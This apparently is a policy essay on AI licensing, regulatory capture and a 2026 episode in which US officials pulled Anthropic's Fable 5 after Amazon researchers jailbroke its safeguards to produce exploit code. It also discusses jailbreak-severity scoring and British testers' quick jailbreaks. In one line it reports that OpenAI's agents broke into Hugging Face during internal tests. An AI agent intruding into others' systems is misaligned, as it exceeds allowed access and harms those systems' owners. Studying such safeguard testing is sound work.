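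Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy real-estate developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurriedly passed a law to head it off. They relied partly on language from technology companies' lobbyists, who softened the requirements, and the agency that later wrote detailed rules heard from the same companies. In its own assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs. But the technology companies had not wanted the law, and even in its weakened form it seems to have left users better off. Dickinson acknowledges that it gave them meaningful new rights.

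Carrigan and Coglianese make a similar criticism of Stigler in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Businesses have often fought new regulation and lost, as many did over environmental rules. Stigler's statistical evidence was also thin. He found that states limited truck weights more strictly where railroads made short hauls and so competed more with trucks, and he took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. But railroads tend to make longer hauls in thinly populated states, where a heavy truck also endangers fewer people, so a government that cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

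### Forty years without a new major airline

The Civil Aeronautics Board is a much stronger case of capture. A 1938 law created the Board and barred airlines from opening interstate routes without its permission. According to Levine's *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry* (1976), Congress passed the law largely at the industry's request, to protect existing airlines from newcomers. Those airlines automatically received certificates for the routes they already flew. The Board never certified a new trunk airline (one that flew the major interstate routes), and mergers reduced the original sixteen to ten.

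Ascik (1978), in *Airline Deregulation*, counts 79 airlines that had applied for trunk certificates since 1950, often offering lower fares. The Civil Aeronautics Board had approved none of them, though it had let 86 new airlines into other parts of the market. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, cites considerable evidence that the Board allowed fares as much as 50 to 100 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Airlines that flew only within California or only within Texas were outside the Board's control and charged about half as much. Their routes were short and busy, which made low fares easier to offer, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

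Critics of AI licensing often cite this record, but the Federal Aviation Administration, not the Board, regulated safety. The Board decided whether "public convenience and necessity" required another airline, so it could reject an applicant that could fly safely. No official was likely to know how many airlines the country needed, a question very close to the one Hayek thought a planner could not answer. Congress ended most of the Board's control over entry in a 1978 law. New airlines soon appeared, although they still needed safety certificates.

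A license protects established companies most when officials can refuse it because the market already has enough suppliers. An AI law could prevent this by requiring the agency to consider only danger and by letting rejected developers appeal. These rules would not remove the fixed cost of licensing or stop the agency from adopting the leading firms' standards.

### Whether AI companies want strict rules

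The leading companies have not lobbied consistently for licensing, which is evidence against the view that it mainly benefits them. A month after Altman's testimony, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

The clearest case is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted nearly every startup. It would have required safety plans and outside audits, and let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The three companies' opposition shows that they will fight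 a rule that falls mostly on themselves, but it doesn't show what they think of licensing, which the bill would not have required.

Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, also writes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and have more often made good use of existing rules.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024). The experts worried mainly that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, and nine mentioned companies managing the information that policymakers receive, much as Dickinson had observed. The impressions of 17 experts can't establish how common capture is, but they suggest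 that a powerful industry may use its influence to avoid rules at least as often as to exclude competitors.

### The argument over Amodei's proposals

In September 2026, two months before he outlined his five elements, Amodei published an essay calling on the major AI companies to slow down together. He proposed evaluators inside every frontier company, common rules for developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, replied that the companies wanted to suspend antitrust law and form a cartel. He added that if they insisted on writing their own framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture."

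The columnist Erick Erickson defends Sacks in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He points out that Amodei wanted the government to help competitors discuss how fast to move, because antitrust law makes such talks risky. The worry is reasonable because companies that agree to release products more slowly may also be agreeing to compete less. A waiting period set by Congress would avoid the negotiations, but it could still preserve the leader's advantage.

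Erickson also argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, whereas the cost of liability grows with what a product does. The September essay did not mention product liability. Amodei's November outline partly addresses this, since it would keep careless companies liable even if they had obeyed the rules.

Karpf shares the suspicion but wants tougher regulation. He thinks Amodei is sincere but that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already has. This is what one would expect from borrowed knowledge. Karpf would rely on government enforcement backed by large fines, and on a Federal Trade Commission more willing to hold companies liable. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also calls for regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI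 to design it. Karpf sees the danger of capture as a reason to keep the companies from writing the rules, rather than a reason to distrust the whole project, as Sacks does.

When Sacks made a similar accusation in October 2025, Amodei replied that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Altman had asked senators in 2023 not to burden small companies. These points are fairly persuasive about startups that buy AI models, but less so about startups that want to build competing ones.

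Altman and Elon Musk, who both run rival AI companies, responded favorably to the September essay, which suggests that it wouldn't help only Anthropic. But it could still favor the leading companies as a group. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November outline had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

A company's motive for proposing a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that a rule can serve both an industry and the public, and that Stigler assumed their interests conflicted without showing that they did. Large American meatpackers came to support federal inspection in 1906 partly because it would reassure their customers, and customers had good reason to want it too.

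Suppose a rule costs developers $5 million a year and prevents $30 million of harm to hospitals. It also discourages a competitor, which costs customers $10 million in higher prices. The rule is still worth having, but it would not be if the loss of competition cost customers $40 million. Both conclusions hold even if the leading developer proposed the rule to make money. That motive is a good reason to check the figures, especially any the developer supplied.

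### Small companies and open models

The simplest way to protect small companies is to exempt those below a certain size. If a license costs $20 million a year, a company that has just passed a $500 million revenue threshold would pay about 4 percent of its revenue, compared with about 40 percent at a $50 million threshold. Americans for Prosperity warned that startups would avoid growing past an arbitrary limit, which is much more likely with the $50 million threshold.

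Congress may well be willing to exempt small firms. Stigler observed that politics often gives them more influence than the market does. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent. But a startup that outgrows the exemption will have to meet standards that older companies helped to write. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for AI research, which would let officials learn from sources other than those companies. An agency could also require test results instead of particular methods, so newcomers would not have to copy the leading firms' methods.

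Developers that publish their models' weights may bear the heaviest burden. Unlike a company that keeps its model on its own servers, they can't filter requests or vet customers once people have downloaded the model, and users can often remove its safeguards with a little extra training. An open developer could therefore find it impossible to meet a standard based on how closed developers work. It may also earn too little from a model it gives away to cover the fixed cost as easily.

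Erickson thinks Meta would be the competitor most exposed to licensing. He writes that its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and that the gap will close unless the federal government preserves it. That forecast is uncertain, but open models put pressure on the prices of closed ones, so customers would lose something if a license drove open models out. Legislators can reduce the burden, as they did in the final version of SB 1047, which did not require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control.

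Some of the extra burden on open developers is justified, because nobody can recall a dangerous open model after its release. An agency could treat open and closed developers alike by testing how much damage a criminal could do with what each makes available. For an open model, the testers would first try to strip out the safeguards. A model some months behind the frontier might still pass. If it failed, the agency would have a good reason to refuse it a license, even if the refusal benefited Anthropic and OpenAI.

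## A test case: US government control of model releases in 2026

In June 2026, a US government order forced two Anthropic AI models off the market. The government had no licensing law or published test, and the president had just signed an executive order disclaiming any mandatory license. Some critics thought officials did not know how to make such a decision. Others blamed a lack of staff and rules, or a president with too much power.

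### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners, under a program called Project Glasswing. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington research center CSIS, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves drugs.

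The government already had some ability to test new models. In May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements earlier. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing.

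A draft executive order would have let developers give the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before release. The White House invited company leaders to a signing on May 21, then canceled it about three hours before. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report that David Sacks called the president that morning, worried that a voluntary review could become licensing. They thought the draft was about as mild as such an order could be, and warned that without an orderly process the government would improvise in a crisis, which they called "a recipe for overreach." The export controls came 17 days later.

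President Trump signed a softer version on June 2. The text of Executive Order 14409, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process with these main features:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models," using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
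- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also work with the government to choose those partners.
- Nothing in the section on new models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit.

The last of these protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what that section authorizes. A later clause preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's existing power over exports.

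### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners. Fable 5 was for the public and has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help someone attack a computer. No developer knows how to stop every "jailbreak," a way of wording requests to get around the safeguards.

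Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening.

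The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and it argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

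Export controls were an odd tool for this danger. They formally restricted only foreign users, so an American criminal would still have been free to use the jailbreak against a hospital. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, and a developer with better records might have kept selling to Americans.

Officials restored access in stages. On June 26 they let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had therefore needed a license to serve foreign users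 for 18 days, despite the disclaimer in the executive order.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had addressed the department's concerns.

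### GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework

While Fable was unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26, but it objected to making such limits the long-term default, saying this would keep the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after what it described as a green light from the government.

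Within days, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials had spent two weeks on a model OpenAI wanted to sell, while a more immediate danger was developing in the company's internal tests.

On August 4, three days after the order's deadline, officials presented the finished voluntary framework to leading AI companies at the White House but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents based on press reports and people familiar with the discussions. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or the risk. Developers can submit such a model for up to 30 days of review by a mixed group of administration officials. During the review, the developer's employees would reportedly have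 limited access to the model, which might reduce the risk from internal use.

The framework appears to leave out open models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. Small developers of open models disagree about whether this helps them. They may face fewer obstacles, but customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved."

A month later, in September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models, or how officials would define a covered model. One source had the impression that the government expected developers to know a new frontier model when they made one. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to share the framework so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

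### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding." It resembles a management-based rule, except that no regulator can enforce it.

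The Accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei called it only "a start," while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

The government kept the powers it had used in June. In October, Londoño (2026) wrote in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government still faced few clear limits on its ability to punish AI companies. By early December, Congress had passed none of the AI safety bills before it.

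### Whether officials knew what they wanted

Ball wrote *What Should Be Done* in late June, while Fable was still off the market. He argued that the administration itself did not know what a developer would have to do before officials felt comfortable letting it publicly release a model as capable as Mythos. He predicted that officials would refuse every request until somebody wrote a standard.

Ball had a stake in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI, whose new model the government was then holding back. He still considered the risks that worried officials to be serious, and he blamed people in and around the administration who had spent a year playing them down.

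Much of what happened supports his diagnosis. The June order to Anthropic did not explain the danger, and the August framework reportedly left its main terms undefined. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

Ball's prediction was less accurate. Officials approved Fable within days of his essay and GPT-5.6 about a week later, both before the framework was ready. He could fairly answer that the approvals were as hard to explain as the refusals. But the default "no" lasted only 18 days for Fable and 13 for GPT-5.6. An 18-day delay still matters to a developer that may lead its rivals for only six months, because it takes up about a tenth of that lead.

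Officials apparently lacked some information that was easy to get, and Hayek's argument has little to do with that kind of ignorance. After the controls took effect, Anthropic tested whether other models could produce the same exploit code that Amazon had obtained from Fable. Every model it tried could, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In the terms of the earlier break-in test, p₁ − p₀ for that code was about zero. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but a government tester with access to the same models could have checked it.

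The downside of a stricter filter is a much better example of dispersed knowledge. Fable may now refuse to help someone repairing a hospital's software, and officials could not have known beforehand how often this would happen or how much it would matter. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. If that is right, government pressure made the product worse for many users without making it much safer.

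Officials also had no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts, but neither did the companies. Anthropic admitted this and proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could obtain it

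Such scores would make a decision easier to explain, but they wouldn't determine how much risk the public should accept. That is partly a question of values, so knowing more about AI would help officials answer it only up to a point.

### Staff, criteria and a law

Many of the government's problems in June had ordinary causes. Ball reported that senior officials fired CAISI's new head, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of his hiring. Ball also wrote that he knew nobody in the administration with experience in frontier AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the executive order left the resources and roles for building the benchmark unclear. The order also assigned the Treasury a new clearinghouse for software flaws, for which the department had not specifically requested money. CSIS worried that the order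 gave political officials too much influence and put agencies with more technical expertise in supporting roles.

The workload was probably manageable. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if it took 30. A well-staffed office could handle two, though 30 days might be too short to find some dangers.

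A government body can quickly learn a good deal about a company's safeguards if it employs people who know how to attack them. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes one of the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that his team developed a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours of getting access to Fable. In two more days of testing, the team extended the method to some multi-step attacks.

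The US government also had some of this knowledge, because it had worked with Anthropic to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Either the people who ordered the shutdown did not have the testers' full assessment, or they gave Amazon's report more weight. Knowledge can be scattered within a government, just as it was within OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

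The lack of a statute made matters worse. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without one, the government can control AI companies only by stretching other laws, such as export laws. Londoño opposes FDA-style approval of AI but thinks this improvised system may be worse, since Congress would at least require a formal agency to publish its reasons and hear appeals. A statute could provide those protections even if officials learned nothing more about AI.

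Publishing criteria is harder because someone has to know what the criteria should be. Agencies had two months to write the August framework, and its undefined terms suggest that a statute could have the same gaps. But outsiders can't easily tell whether officials were unable to define those terms or decided to keep the definitions secret.

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) is more optimistic about the executive order. It argues that the hacking benchmark was a sound start and that the main flaw was making the review voluntary, because a reckless developer could decline it. Whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw is a fairly objective question, but it is harder to agree on whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

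That is a good argument for the benchmark, but the benchmark could not have resolved the June dispute. Officials were worried about Fable 5's safeguards, and the benchmark measures raw hacking ability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so both would fall above any threshold or both below it. The benchmark can determine which models need a review, but reviewers would need another test, perhaps based on jailbreak scores, to decide which ones a company may release.

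### What the government may have known

The government may have had good reasons that it could not share. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that no company does, and they might have known of a group trying to break Fable's safeguards. But the only public evidence came from Amazon. News of the problem Amazon noticed reached the White House within about three days, which is some evidence that regulators can collect scattered knowledge. Officials then had to judge what the report meant, and they seem to have found that much harder.

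The talks over GPT-5.6 may be a better example of useful government knowledge. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and others. The officials may have pointed out dangers that OpenAI had missed, but even a company that learned nothing from such talks would have a reason to make changes while waiting for permission, and to speak well of the officials afterward.

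Ignorance can also justify a short pause. On June 12, officials could not be sure that Amazon's technique was harmless, and British testers had just reported progress toward a jailbreak that would unlock a much wider range of attacks. If the worst case was serious enough, withdrawing Fable for a few days while experts investigated could have been sensible. Even then, the danger would not excuse the lack of an explanation, and checking whether weaker models could do the same thing should not have taken 18 days.

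The pause hurt trust as well as sales. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers, especially in Europe, began to doubt whether they could rely on American models. More American companies were also discussing open models, the most capable of which were Chinese. If enough customers switch, the government will be reviewing models that fewer people use.

### Power without published rules

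The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, worries less about what officials know than about what a president could do with unchecked control over releases. It warns that the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" and give it the newest models before an election, while denying the Democrats access. It also warns that the president could approve a model from a company in which his family had invested and block a competitor's. Both examples are hypothetical, and the group grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

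The evidence that officials were punishing Anthropic is mixed. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic also received an order in June, while OpenAI received a request. But Anthropic had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which could explain the harsher treatment. Officials also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon.

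### Telling ignorance from incapacity

The episode involved one country, two developers and three models, with no comparison case. Nobody can say what would have happened if Fable had stayed on the market, or if a well-staffed agency had applied a published test to it. Most supporters of licensing want something closer to such an agency. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence about improvised control by an unprepared government, but weak evidence about licensing in general.

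Better evidence would come from watching what happens as the government gains staff, rules and perhaps a statute:

| What to observe | If officials mainly lacked staff, rules or a law | If the knowledge is truly out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for release | They appear and remain usable for several generations of models | They stay vague, or officials have to rewrite them for each new model |
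| Two expert teams reviewing the same model separately | They usually agree | They often disagree, even with enough time and access |
| Serious jailbreaks found after approval | They become rarer as the agency hires experts | They stay about as common |
| Estimates of how many harmless requests a safeguard will block | They come close to the figures from real use | They are often badly wrong |

Durable criteria would not be enough by themselves, since a vague rule never goes out of date and a precise one could last only because nobody updates it. Asking developers to predict the result before each review would help. If they usually predict correctly, the criteria are clear, and the later record of jailbreaks and attacks can show whether the criteria are effective.

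Political favoritism would leave different signs. Officials might have clear criteria and skilled reviewers but waive the criteria for friends or delay opponents' models. Written reasons for each decision would make favoritism easier to detect, because outsiders could check whether similar test results led to similar decisions.

In September 2026 outsiders could do little of this because the framework was still secret. But people can use each major release since August to test whether the framework works, if officials publish what they decided and why.
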